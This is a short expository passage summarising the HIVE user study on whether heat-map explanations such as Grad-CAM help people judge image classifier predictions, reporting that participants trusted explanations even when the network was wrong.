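*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people judge individual predictions, with nearly 1,000 participants. Grad-CAM was the only ordinary heat map in the study, and the other explanations came from networks designed to be easier to interpret. In one task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to identify the correct class.

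Participants tended to trust the explanations even when the network was wrong, and the explanations weren't distinct enough for them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. A Grad-CAM map for the wrong bird species can highlight the same head and wings as the map for the right one. The study didn't include LIME, RISE or occlusion, so it can't show whether maps made by hiding regions would have been easier to judge.
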